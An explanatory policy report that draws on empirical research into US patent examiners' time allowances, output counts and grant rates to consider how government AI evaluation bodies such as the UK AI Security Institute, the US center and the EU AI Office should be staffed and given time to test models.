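# Lessons from patent examination quality research for staffing AI evaluation bodies

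## How patent offices and AI evaluation bodies review applicants' submissions

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, generally for up to 20 years. Governments grant patents through patent offices, where officials called patent examiners decide whether each application meets the legal requirements. Examiners have limited time to review technical applications written by people who want them approved. An invalid patent, one granted without meeting the requirements, can force businesses to pay for technology that should have been free to them. Economists and legal scholars have therefore spent more than two decades measuring how examiners decide and what leads to bad decisions.

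Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies that do a somewhat similar job for artificial intelligence. These AI evaluation bodies test advanced AI models or review the evidence that developers submit about them. Like patent examiners, their staff have to judge something complicated, and much of their information comes from a company that wants to go ahead. A government deciding how many reviewers to hire, and how much time to give them for each model, has no long record of AI reviews to consult, but it can consult the long record of patent reviews. However, the patent studies covered only patent offices, so applying their results to AI is an inference. How far it holds depends on how similar the two kinds of review are.

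### One application, from filing to decision

Suppose an inventor has made a fishing lure that lights up as an angler pulls it through the water, and she applies to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). The two main parts of her application are the specification, which describes the lure and how to make it, and the claims, which are numbered statements that define what the patent would cover. Claim 1 might cover any fishing lure with a hollow body and a lamp that switches on when the lure moves. A claim this broad would give her control over many lit lures, but it is also more likely to overlap with an earlier invention.

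She also has to disclose any relevant prior art she knows about, such as earlier patents, papers and products, so that the examiner can judge whether the lure is new against it. She lists it in an information disclosure statement. US law does not require her to search for prior art.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes in *Intellectual Property* (2025) how a patent application reaches an examiner. Staff check that the application is complete. Contractors then classify it by technology, which determines which of nine technology centers receives it and which art unit within that center. An art unit is a group of examiners who specialize in one field. *Empirical Scholarship on the Prosecution Process at the PTO*, by the law professors Frakes and Wasserman, puts its size at eight to fifteen examiners. The unit's supervisor assigns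 the application to one of them.

That examiner reads the file, searches for prior art that the inventor did not list, and measures each claim against four legal requirements:

- Eligible subject matter. Nobody can patent a law of nature, a natural phenomenon or an abstract idea. A lure passes easily.
- Novelty. The invention must be new. A single older document that shows a lure with every feature in claim 1 is enough to defeat the claim.
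- Nonobviousness. The invention must be more than an obvious extension of what already existed, in the eyes of a person with ordinary skill in the field.
- Clear disclosure. The application must describe the invention fully enough for a skilled person to make and use it, and must set out the claims clearly.

Examiners spend most of their effort on novelty and nonobviousness, because both depend on everything published before. According to GAO, searching that earlier work can take about half of the time an examiner has for an application.

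Suppose the examiner finds an old patent for a lure with a motion-activated lamp. She writes a first office action, a decision with reasons, rejecting claim 1 because the lure is not new. The inventor's attorney replies by amending the claim to require that the lamp draw its power from a tiny turbine inside the lure. The examiner searches again, finds an article about turbine-powered lamps on fishing floats, and must decide whether combining the two would have been obvious. She then issues a second decision, which allows the claims or finally rejects them.

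After a "final" rejection, the inventor can give up, but can also appeal to a board inside the patent office or start the examination over with a further filing. Some applications pass entirely at the first examination, but more often the examiner rejects at least some of the claims. Frakes and Wasserman cite work by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat, who found that the vast majority of issued patents had their claims amended first. A count of approvals and refusals therefore leaves out much of what examiners achieve, since the lure patent may be approved but cover far fewer lures than the inventor first asked for.

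Junior patent examiners need a primary examiner's approval before a decision goes out. Primary examiners have signatory authority, which lets them issue decisions on their own signature, although a supervisor still reviews a sample of their work.

Examiners get about 20 hours per application on average, according to GAO, or 19 according to Frakes and Wasserman. The hours cover reading, searching, writing, replying to the applicant's arguments and often interviewing the attorney, over a process that may last several years. The office adjusts the allowance for technology and seniority. In GAO's example, an examiner gets 16.6 hours for a fishing lure and 27.7 for an application on satellite communication. A junior examiner may get 30.2 hours for the same lure, more than double what the most senior grade receives. The office then uses work credits called counts to set how many applications each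 examiner must complete.

In fiscal year 2024 the office received about 527,000 new applications and granted about 365,000 patents, some of them on applications from earlier years. It had 8,944 examiners at the end of that year, or roughly 59 new applications per examiner.

### Approval by default

Now suppose that the examiner searches for ten hours and finds no older lure with a lamp. She cannot refuse the patent just because she suspects that one exists, even if that suspicion is reasonable in a field as old as fishing tackle. Frakes and Wasserman explain that an incoming application is presumed valid, so the law expects her to grant the patent unless she finds and sets out reasons why it fails the requirements within the time she has.

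This rule of approval by default puts the burden of proof on the reviewer. The examiner has to show that somebody has made such a lure before, rather than the inventor having to show that nobody has. A thorough search that finds nothing therefore leads to the same result as a hurried search that finds nothing, and the granted patent gives a reader little help in telling which was done. A shortage of time should also push errors mostly toward granting. Researchers have been able to test this last prediction because of two unusual features of patent examination.

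### Why researchers can tell causes from coincidences

In most studies of officials' decisions, it is hard to separate an official's leniency from the quality of the cases she receives. If one examiner approves 80 percent of her applications and a colleague approves 50 percent, the first may be more lenient, or she may have received better applications. Nobody can tell which from the approval rates alone.

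In US art units the second explanation is much weaker, because supervisors assign applications more or less at random. Former supervisors confirmed this in telephone interviews with Frakes and Wasserman, and added that they did not evaluate the substance of an application before assigning it. Over a few hundred cases, two colleagues in the same unit should therefore receive about the same mix of strong and weak inventions, so most of a 30-point gap between them must come from the examiners. The same reasoning applies to changes in an examiner's working conditions, such as the number of hours she gets. If her decisions shift while the incoming mix stays the same, the change in conditions is the likely cause.

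Assignment is close to random only within an art unit, so it cannot support a comparison between an examiner of lures and an examiner of satellites. GAO's account is also in some tension with random assignment, because it describes classification as a way of routing each application to an examiner with the right technical expertise. If that matching sometimes extends to individual examiners within a unit, specialists get different cases from their colleagues and the comparison is less reliable. "Almost at random" is still a fair description, but a careful study will check that colleagues' incoming applications are similar.

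Inventors also often seek protection for one invention in several countries. Each office judges it separately, which gives researchers a second opinion. Frakes and Wasserman describe a study in which Zhen Lei and Brian Wright examined how inventions with US patents fared at the European Patent Office, which applies essentially similar standards but spends considerably more on each application. They treated a European refusal as a sign that the US patent was weak. Refusal was more likely when the US examiner had found a larger share of the potentially citable prior art. Lei and Wright read this as evidence that US examiners search harder when they sense a weak application. Since every invention in the sample had received a US patent, examiners seem able to recognize weak applications but still grant some of them.

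### What "quality" means when nobody can observe it

The USPTO defines a quality patent as one issued in compliance with the legal requirements. The definition is clear, but nobody can directly observe whether a patent meets it. For example, a patent on a fishing lure is invalid if an older catalogue shows the same lure, even if the catalogue is unindexed and nobody ever finds it.

The grant rate, the share of decided applications that end in a patent, is hard to calculate. A refused applicant can start again, so researchers have to decide whether to count a second filing as a new application or as the old one returning. Estimates reviewed by Frakes and Wasserman range from below 50 percent to as high as 97 percent, depending largely on such choices. Even an agreed figure would not show whether examiners grant too many patents. A rate of 70 percent is too high if only half of the applications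 deserve patents, and too low if nearly all of them do. Researchers therefore rely on three indirect measures of quality.

The comparison with European decisions just described comes closest to showing what US examiners would decide if they had more resources, and it can cover applications the US office refused as well as those it granted. But the two offices' standards are only "essentially similar", and an applicant may amend the claims differently in each place, in which case the two offices are judging different texts. The comparison also includes only inventions whose owners applied in both places. Because applying abroad costs money, owners tend to do it for inventions they expect to be valuable, so the results may not hold for other inventions.

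When a patent owner sues, the accused company can argue that the patent is invalid, and the court examines the question with far more care than a 20-hour review allows. GAO cites a study by John Allison, Mark Lemley and David Schwartz in which about 40 percent of litigated patents turned out to be invalid. That percentage should not be applied to all patents, because litigated patents are a small and unrepresentative group. Litigants filed about 3,900 patent lawsuits in US district courts in 2024, while the USPTO has issued more than 12 million patents since it began. The USPTO has pointed out that accused companies often pay for a license when the patent is strong and go to court when it is weak, which would raise the share found invalid. Legal standards can also change between grant and trial, so a court may invalidate a patent that the examiner decided correctly under the law at the time.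 Courts in these suits rule only on granted patents, so their decisions provide no evidence about good inventions that the office turned away.

*Internal re-review.* A quality assurance office inside the USPTO takes a random sample of completed office actions and has specialists check them again. Because the sample is random, it avoids the selection problem of the courts. For fiscal year 2023, the office reported compliance of between 92 and 98 percent on each of the four requirements taken separately, but only 84 percent of the actions met all four. The combined figure is lower because different actions can fail on different requirements, so the separate figures alone give too good an impression. The larger weakness is that the USPTO is reviewing its own work. The inspector general of the Commerce Department, the USPTO's parent, concluded in 2021 that the review practices may not give an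 accurate measure of examination quality.

The 84 percent from internal review and the 40 percent from the courts describe different groups of patents, so both could be right, though they are sometimes treated as contradictory. A finding about examiners is most convincing when it appears under more than one of the three measures, because the measures have different flaws.

### What an AI developer submits

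The closest thing in AI to a patent application is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

- Claim. A chatbot, released to the public with its safeguards switched on, will not give a person without scientific training meaningful help in making a biological weapon.
- Argument. The model knows enough to be of some help, so safety depends on the safeguards. These refuse dangerous requests, and a separate filter catches most of the answers that slip past the refusals. An attacker would have to defeat both.
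- Evidence. Over several weeks, 40 specialists tried to get dangerous answers out of the system. The developer reports how often they succeeded, how long it took them, and how useful biologists judged the answers to be.

A reviewer can challenge the claim, the argument or the evidence. The claim may be too narrow, for instance if it leaves out trained scientists. The argument may have a gap, for instance if one trick defeats both the refusals and the filter, so that they don't work as two separate barriers. The evidence may be thin, since 40 specialists working for a few weeks will try only a small part of what the public will try. The developer chose the claim, the argument and the tests, just as the inventor chose the wording of her claims.

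A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, which on paper is the reverse of the patent rule. If the evidence is missing, the case fails, and the reviewer does not have to show that the chatbot is dangerous. Whether the developer bears the burden in practice depends on what the reviewing body has the power to do when a reviewer remains unconvinced.

### The evaluation bodies in late 2026

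**The United Kingdom.** The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which dates from November 2023, describes its work as researching the capabilities and impacts of advanced AI, and developing and testing ways to reduce the risks. Developers mainly give it early access to the models themselves. A patent examiner reads a description of an invention, whereas AISI's staff can run the model and try to break its safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities this way before models were released.

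AISI's legal position is much weaker than its technical one. It is not a regulator, and developers cooperate with it voluntarily. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. They include no statutory power to obtain access to a model, no requirement for proof of safety before release, no independent verification of developers' safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. AISI therefore cannot require developers to submit a model, or reject one as a patent office can reject an application.

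Events in autumn 2026 showed how much the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on goodwill for access to new models. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the explanation, "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the US government had dropped its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) presented this as a softer American stance on international safety work. By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, AISI regained access after 17 days,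 but it had no legal means of ending the interruption.

Money is less of a problem. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute on 24 October. More funding buys more testers and computing, but it does not create a right to examine models, and it does not settle whether the tests are good enough. At the end of November AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. The same day Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but he required neither. The announcement, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need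 to draw a line in the sand* (2026), also promised proposals for international standards.

**The United States.** The American counterpart is in the Commerce Department, which also houses the patent office. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI.

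In April the government hired a director for the center and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now filling in as director. Other staff have also left. The center has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on the safety of AI systems. Its relations with developers began under President Biden, when companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models. CBS News reported that President Trump's administration finalized a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September.

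It is also unclear who directs the center. The administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would answer to two presidential advisers whom the commerce secretary had invited to co-manage the center six months earlier. In November, ABC News reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Being closer to the president could both bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, as some think, and let politics alter or mute its findings, as critics fear.

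The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and works under a statute, the EU's AI Act. The Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents. Developers that have signed the accompanying code of practice also send the Office a written report on each such model, which is the closest existing equivalent to a patent applicant's file. The Act allows the Commission to demand documents, to evaluate a model itself, to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It set 2 August 2026 as the date from which these enforcement powers apply. The Act does not require developers to get the Office's approval before putting a model on the market.

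### How far the likeness goes

The biggest difference is that a developer can release a model in Britain or the United States without the agreement of AISI or CAISI, whereas an inventor has no patent until an examiner approves it. The inventor therefore answers the examiner's objections and narrows her claims. In effect, approval by default is stronger for AI models than for patents. An examiner who can state a good reason will stop a patent, but an AISI tester who can do the same still has to persuade the developer or the public. A body in that position depends heavily on being able to publish, so CAISI's silence is a more serious loss than a patent office's would be.

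AI reviews will also be much harder to study than patent examination. There are too few models for researchers to learn anything from random assignment. The second-opinion method might still work, because two bodies that test the same model separately can compare results, and the September dispute was about which government would test the same models first. But one of the two no longer publishes, so outsiders cannot make that comparison.

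| | US patent office | AI evaluation bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | About 527,000 new applications in fiscal 2024 | Far fewer, from a small number of developers |
| Stakes of a wrong approval | Unjustified fees and lawsuits; a court can cancel the patent later | Possibly large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons; nobody can recall a model once its weights are public |
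| Power to refuse | Yes, if the examiner states a legal reason | None in the UK or US; the EU can restrict or recall a model but does not license it beforehand |
| Does the object change after review? | Hardly: the grant fixes the text of the claims | Yes: developers update models, alter safeguards and connect them to new tools |

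## Time per case and the tendency to approve

If examiners approve by default when they are short of time, those with the fewest hours per application should grant the most patents. Senior examiners get the fewest hours, and earlier researchers had found that they do grant more. But senior examiners also differ from junior ones in other ways. A conference discussant, writing on the blog Written Description, listed three possible explanations: senior examiners may have lost touch with recent science, they may have come to favor patent owners, or they may be short of time. More hours per application would help only if shortage of time is the cause.

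In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) tested whether having less time makes examiners more likely to approve applications by following the same examiners through successive promotions. Each promotion raised an examiner's federal pay grade and cut the hours allotted per application, usually by 10 to 15 percent.

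### The same examiners with fewer hours

Frakes and Wasserman collected the records of 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onward and decided by July 2012. They obtained the pay grade and length of service of about 9,000 examiners through freedom of information requests. Their main estimates use about 1.16 million of the applications and compare each examiner's grant rates across pay grades, so an examiner who is equally lenient at every grade does not distort the result.

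The hours in the table are for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, while the changes in grant rate are for all fields combined.

| Pay grade | Hours per AI application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) | The same rise after controlling for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
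| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13 with partial signatory authority | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

An examiner at GS-14 has about half the hours per application that she had at GS-7, and her grant rate is 18.6 percentage points higher. This is a large change, given that examiners granted 68 percent of all the applications. Some of the increase comes from experience, because grant rates rise in an examiner's first few years regardless of her grade, so the 10.3-point figure is the better estimate of the effect of the promotions themselves.

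The researchers checked whether promoted examiners were receiving better applications. The share of applications that inventors had already filed abroad did not change meaningfully with promotion, and the share from large organizations was flat from GS-11 upward. Grant rates rose with promotion in each of 37 technology groups, although in a few they fell at first. Among only the examiners who had climbed from GS-7 to GS-14, grant rates rose 10.4 percentage points, even without the control for experience.

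There is little evidence on how each early promotion affects examiners who move quickly through the lower grades. Grade can be separated from experience only because some examiners stay at one grade for several years, and these examiners may differ from those who are promoted quickly.

Frakes and Wasserman also estimated that if every examiner had as much time as a GS-7, the office's grant rate would fall by roughly 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year. That calculation uses the larger estimates, which don't control for experience. With the smaller estimates, which do, the fall is about 7 points, or a little over 20,000 patents a year. Whether that would be worth the extra salaries depends on how much invalid patents cost.

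### What examiners do less of

Higher grant rates alone do not prove that examiners are examining applications less carefully, because a promoted examiner might be better at spotting good inventions. So the researchers looked at three further signs.

A shortage of time should reduce rejections for obviousness first, because they take the most work. The examiner usually has to piece the invention together from several documents. Obviousness made up about 45 percent of the grounds on which examiners rejected applications, and that share was 5 points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. Controlling for experience barely changed this difference. Rejections on other grounds leveled out but did not fall.

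The evidence on searching is weaker. In the average granted patent, the examiner supplied about 55 percent of the listed prior art and the applicant supplied the rest. The examiner's share was 5 percentage points lower at GS-14, but only 2 points lower after controlling for experience. The researchers admit that this share is a crude measure of effort, and it is available only for granted patents.

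Finally, they looked at about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, both of which spend more on each application. Forty-four percent of these inventions won approval from both foreign offices. Patents that US examiners granted at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to have won both approvals than patents granted at GS-7. Suppose an examiner grants 100 patents and the foreign offices accept 50 of the inventions. If she then grants 15 more, and the foreign offices accept only 5 of those, her overall share drops from 50 to 48 percent. Such a drop means that the extra patents are weaker on average than the others. It does not prove that they are invalid, because a weaker patent can still meet the legal requirements.

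### Why a hurried examiner approves

Besides approval by default, Frakes and Wasserman give several reasons to expect a hurried examiner to err mostly by approving bad applications rather than refusing good ones. An approval needs essentially no written justification, so even a vague, poorly argued rejection takes longer to write. A weak rejection also doesn't finish the case, because the applicant will reply and the examiner will have to spend more time on that reply. She also risks an appeal, or criticism from whoever reviews her work.

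A simple calculation shows how much difference search time can make. Suppose that 40 of every 100 applications have a flaw, such as an old document that already describes the invention. The examiner refuses an application if she finds a flaw and approves it otherwise. If each hour of searching gives her the same chance of finding a flaw she has not yet found, the probability that she still misses it after t hours is exp(−kt), where k is larger for flaws that are easier to find.

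If k = 0.1, she has roughly a one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw each hour. With 20 hours she misses exp(−2), or 13.5 percent, of the flaws, and so approves 5.4 flawed applications out of every 100 she receives. With 10 hours she misses exp(−1), or 36.8 percent, and approves 14.7. Her grant rate rises from 65.4 to 74.7 percent, although the applications are no better. These figures are made up, so the similarity between this increase and the 10.3-point rise proves nothing.

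The effect of halving the time depends heavily on how hard the flaws are to find:

| How hard the flaw is to find | Missed in 20 hours | Missed in 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (k = 0.5) | Under 0.01% | 0.7% |
| Moderate (k = 0.1) | 13.5% | 36.8% |
| Very hard (k = 0.02) | 67.0% | 81.9% |

Halving the time per case causes the largest absolute increase in the share of flaws missed among moderately difficult flaws, because examiners catch almost all the easy ones and miss most of the very hard ones on either schedule. The relative increase is largest for a reviewer who used to be thorough, because halving the time turns the share of missed flaws into its square root. A reviewer who missed 1 percent will miss 10 percent.

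In real searches, examiners look in the most promising places first, so they probably find less in their later hours than in their early ones. There are also some documents they won't find however long they search.

### Fewer hours or more independence?

Promotion gives an examiner more authority as well as less time per case. At GS-13 she can earn partial signatory authority, which lets her sign her own first office actions, and at GS-14 she gets full authority. She may approve more applications after a promotion because nobody is checking her work, rather than because she has less time.

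Frakes and Wasserman answer that grant rates also rise with the earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in authority. In the estimates that control for experience, 6.6 of the 10.3 points come before the examiner can sign anything alone. They concede that supervisors may informally relax as an examiner moves up. But an examiner who was merely slacking would have no particular reason to cut back on obviousness rejections, which take the most time.

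Grant rates jump when an examiner is promoted and then tend to drift down while she stays at the same grade. From her ninth year at GS-14, an examiner's grant rate is more than 5 points below its level when she reached that grade. Supervision could explain this only if supervisors loosened their checks at each promotion and then slowly tightened them. More plausibly, examiners gradually learn to work within the shorter time per case. The pattern also counts against higher pay as the cause, since examiners keep getting raises within a grade while their grant rates fall.

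These are good arguments, but they do not rule out some role for independence. The two promotions that bring signing authority each cut the hours by about 8 percent, less than any of the others. Yet each adds nearly 2 percentage points to the grant rate, about as much as the promotion to GS-13, which cuts the hours by 13 percent. If only hours mattered, the smaller cuts should have had smaller effects. But given the margins of error, the differences are too small to support a firm conclusion either way.

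### Drug patents and the extra two hours

*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020), a later study by the same researchers, deals with this objection better. It divides patents on drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration into primary patents, which cover the active ingredient, and secondary patents, which cover other features, such as the dose, a slow-release version, or a capsule in place of an injection.

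Examination time should matter less for active ingredients. The application gives a chemical structure, the office has good tools for searching structures, and the law has fairly clear rules on when a similar compound counts as obvious. Whether a slow-release version of a known drug would have been obvious is a vaguer question, and the documents that would help answer it could be almost anywhere. In the calculation above, k is higher for active ingredients.

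The researchers knew the exact day of each promotion, so they could compare patents granted in the year before it with those granted in the year after. They measured quality by the European office's decision on the same invention. European acceptance of secondary patents fell by 9.7 percentage points after a promotion, from an average of 86 percent. For active ingredients it fell by 2.3 points, which can't be distinguished from no change in a sample of 162. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

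The fall persisted for several quarters, but by the end of the year after the promotion European acceptance was back to about where it had been. Examiners may have adapted to the shorter hours. They may instead have been extra careful while hoping for promotion and relaxed once they had it. However, the researchers found little relationship between the quality of an examiner's patents and how fast she rose, so extra care would not have helped her much. They also found signs of a smaller fall where the European office had acted first, when the US examiner might have been able to use its search report. An examiner who was simply relaxing would have had no reason to slip less in those cases.

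The strongest evidence comes from a change in examination time rather than from promotions. In February 2010, the USPTO gave every examiner two more hours per application, regardless of grade. European acceptance of secondary patents then rose, while acceptance of active-ingredient patents did not change. Nobody's signing authority had changed, so greater independence cannot explain the rise. However, the office also revised its work credits and performance appraisals in 2010, which may have contributed. The unchanged result for active-ingredient patents only partly rules this out, because better incentives might also have mainly affected the harder cases.

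### Busy examiners

Examiners can also run short of time because too much work arrives at once. According to Managing IP's *KIPO looks to reduce examiner workload*, the average South Korean examiner handled 207 patents in 2014, more than examiners at the US or European offices. Oh and Kim (2017), in *Examination workloads, grant decision bias and examination quality of patent office*, found that examiners became more likely to grant a patent rather than reject it as their workload increased. This effect does not depend on promotions, so the objections about independence and pay do not apply.

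Shu, Tian and Zhan (2022), in *Patent quality, firm value, and investor underreaction*, found that patents allowed by busy examiners were of significantly lower quality on a broad set of measures, though the effect was weaker for experienced examiners. It is hard to show that busyness was the cause, because busy examiners may also receive different applications. Plausibly Exogenous' *Examiner Attention* (2022) describes how the researchers dealt with this. When an applicant company's share price drops sharply, they assume that its application draws the examiner's attention away from the others on her desk. They then track those other applications, whose owners had nothing to do with the drop. The method is clever, but it requires examiners to notice and respond to share prices, which is a less obvious assumption than that an examiner with 23 hours does less than one with 45. It also measures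 distraction rather than a shortage of allotted hours.

None of these studies is conclusive alone, but they all found that pressure leads to more approvals or weaker patents, even though they examined different sources of pressure and used different measures of quality.

### The 2019 increase and the claim of diminishing returns

The USPTO's time allowances stayed largely the same from 1976 to 2019, apart from the two hours added in 2010. In 2019 the office reviewed them and raised the average by about 9 percent, with the amount varying by the complexity of the application. Examiners told GAO in 2024 that this was not enough. GAO held six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly selected examiners. In most of the groups, examiners said they often do not complete a thorough search for prior art. In all six, they said it was hard to get extra time for a difficult application, and one said that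 asking for it was "a cardinal sin" in her art unit. Examiners in all six groups also said they worked unpaid hours or used paid leave to keep up.

GAO did not measure how common the unpaid work is. If it is widespread, each hour matters more than the promotion studies imply, because examiners lose fewer working hours than the official schedule shows. For example, an examiner who loses ten hours of her allowance but makes up three at home loses only seven hours of actual work.

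Officials at the office replied that more time brings diminishing returns and that surveys show applicants are satisfied. In the calculation above, each added hour does catch fewer flaws than the one before, but that is true at any level of staffing, including one that is far too low. A better test of staffing is how many flaws examiners still miss. With k = 0.1, increasing examination time by 9 percent from 20 hours would reduce wrongful approvals from 5.4 to 4.5 per 100 applications. That improvement would be worth having but easy to overlook in the office's annual figures.

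By the office's own account, the new allowances took full effect at the start of fiscal year 2020. Its quality reviewers found at least one legal error in 2,708 of about 12,000 office actions that year and in 1,984 of about 12,000 in fiscal year 2023, a fall of 27 percent. The office believes that the increase worked, but both figures come from after the increase, so comparing them doesn't measure its effect. Between the two years, the office also rewrote its performance appraisals and introduced new search tools.

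The office also argued that examiners have enough time because more than 45 percent of them exceeded 103 percent of their output goal in 2023. But examiners can exceed the goal by ending their searches early, so this figure does not show that they have enough time.

GAO concluded that the office had not rigorously evaluated how examination time affects compliance with the law, because it had never set quality goals for the increase in time. The claim of diminishing returns is therefore untested. The office could have tested it easily by giving the extra hours to some art units a year before the others.

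### Does time bind at AI evaluation bodies?

Time is a limiting factor when more of it would change the result. AI evaluation bodies review too few models for an equivalent of the studies of patent examiners' promotions, so the evidence is mostly what testers have said about their periods of access before a release.

- In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days for safety evaluations. Testers of GPT-4, which came out in 2023, had six months. One of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months.
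- METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release in April 2025. It described the time as relatively short. It had tried only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, and it expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.
- The British and American government institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in autumn 2024. They called their findings preliminary and said that more time and resources could have widened them.

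These statements come from people with a stake in longer access, and three cases are too few to show what is normal in late 2026. The GPT-4 tester's account is still hard to dismiss, because if testers found dangerous capabilities after two months, a three-week test would have missed them unless the testers had worked much faster.

Shortage of time probably makes AI testers err toward approval as well, though this is an inference from how the tests work. Much of the work is finding out what a model can do at its best. Testers who have not yet found the right tools or instructions will record a lower score than the model could reach, so a hurried test tends to make a model look less dangerous than it is. In Britain and the United States, the institutes' lack of power to refuse approval adds to this tendency, because a developer can go ahead when the testers run out of time.

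The comparison with patents is weaker for working hours. A patent examiner works through her 20 hours alone, while an institute that puts 30 people on a model for three weeks has 3,600 working hours. In principle, the institute can make up for a short access period by adding staff. In the search calculation, doubling the number of testers helps as much as doubling the number of days, provided the testers can divide up the work.

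Some of the work cannot be split among more people. A tester who finds a strange behavior in the second week needs time to find the cause, and a trial that follows novices over a month cannot finish in a week. Only longer access will help with tests like these. The British institute cannot demand longer access, and in autumn 2026 it went 17 days without new American models, nearly as long as METR's whole test of o3.

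An evaluation body could check whether its testers have too little time by logging the day they find each flaw. If they find 12 flaws in the first half of the access period and 6 in the second, with the same number of people working throughout, the rate of discovery has halved. If it keeps halving over each further period of that length, 6 more flaws remain, a quarter of the total of 24. If the second half had produced only one flaw, the testers could be much more confident that they were nearly finished. The estimate will usually be too low, because testers find the easy flaws first and the remaining ones are harder than average. It would still help a director decide what to ask for. If testers are still finding flaws quickly when access ends, and more testers would not have sped up the work, she needs longer access more than new staff.

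## Output targets, deadlines and bonuses

The US patent office sets its examiners an output target rather than timing them on each application, so an examiner who spends longer on one case has to save time on others. The way the office scores output therefore influences which parts of the work examiners do thoroughly and which they rush.

### How an examiner earns counts

The patent office measures examiners' output in counts. GAO reports that a first office action earns 1.25 counts and each later step earns up to 0.5. Each application is worth 2 counts in total, according to USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025), a set of slides for the public. An examiner who approves an application in her first action earns both counts at once, according to Wilson-deGrazia's doctoral thesis, *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics* (2019).

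To turn counts into a target, the office divides the hours it allows for the technology by a factor for the examiner's grade. The factor is 0.7 at GS-7, 1 at GS-12 and 1.35 at GS-14. Each count is worth half of the resulting hours. The office then adds up the hours an examiner has earned and divides them by the hours she spent examining. In the USPTO's example, an examiner who earned 72.7 hours in 69 hours of examining scores 105 percent.

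An examiner who gets 16.6 hours for a fishing lure application has 8.3 hours per count. She gets credit for 10.4 hours for a first action and about 4 hours at most for a later step. In fiscal year 2025, examiners spent about 77 percent of their time on examination, or 62 hours every two weeks. To score 100 percent, she needs about 7.5 counts in those 62 hours, which means five first actions and two or three later steps.

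Examiners receive bonuses for meeting or exceeding their output and timeliness targets, but GAO found no similar reward for quality. One examiner in its focus groups said that examiners can survive criticism of the quality of their work but will lose their jobs if they miss their output targets. A former official told Congress much the same in 2014. These are opinions rather than measurements, but economists would expect strong rewards for the easily measured part of a job to draw effort away from a part that is harder to measure.

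### Claims that change after the first action

The office gives examiners most of their credit for the first action because it wants them to raise every objection early. This works well if the claims stay roughly the same afterwards, but an applicant can rewrite them completely in her reply.

Suppose the lure inventor first claims any lure with a lamp, and the examiner spends her ten hours on lamps. The inventor then replaces all the claims with new ones about turbines, batteries and the shape of the hull. The examiner now needs to do a new search, but she gets only about four hours of credit for a final rejection. One examiner told GAO that nobody could re-examine an entire set of claims in four hours.

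In the USPTO's own survey, examiners said that some applicants deliberately write vague, very broad claims at first and then amend them heavily to force an approval. USPTO officials acknowledged the practice but gave a more innocent explanation, which is that applicants may not know at first whether an invention will sell, so they spend little on the early claims and pay for careful ones later. Both explanations are plausible, and GAO's evidence does not show how common either motive is.

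The office could correct the credit without determining the motive, because the extra work is the same either way. It already adjusts credit for other differences in workload. In October 2025 it cut the credit from 2 counts to 1.5 for applications whose claims a foreign office had already found allowable. Its slides include no matching increase for heavily rewritten claims.

### What happens on the last day

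Examiners have to meet their targets every two weeks and every quarter. Frakes and Wasserman (2020) found in *Procrastination at the Patent Office?* that examiners completed nearly half of their first reviews on the last day of the two-week period.

Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners approved applications far less often in first actions finished on the last day than in those finished earlier, even though examiners with fewer hours approve more. The gap was between 60 and 100 percent of the average approval rate at that stage. About 9 percent of first actions in Wilson-deGrazia's data were approvals, so the gap was probably between 5 and 9 percentage points.

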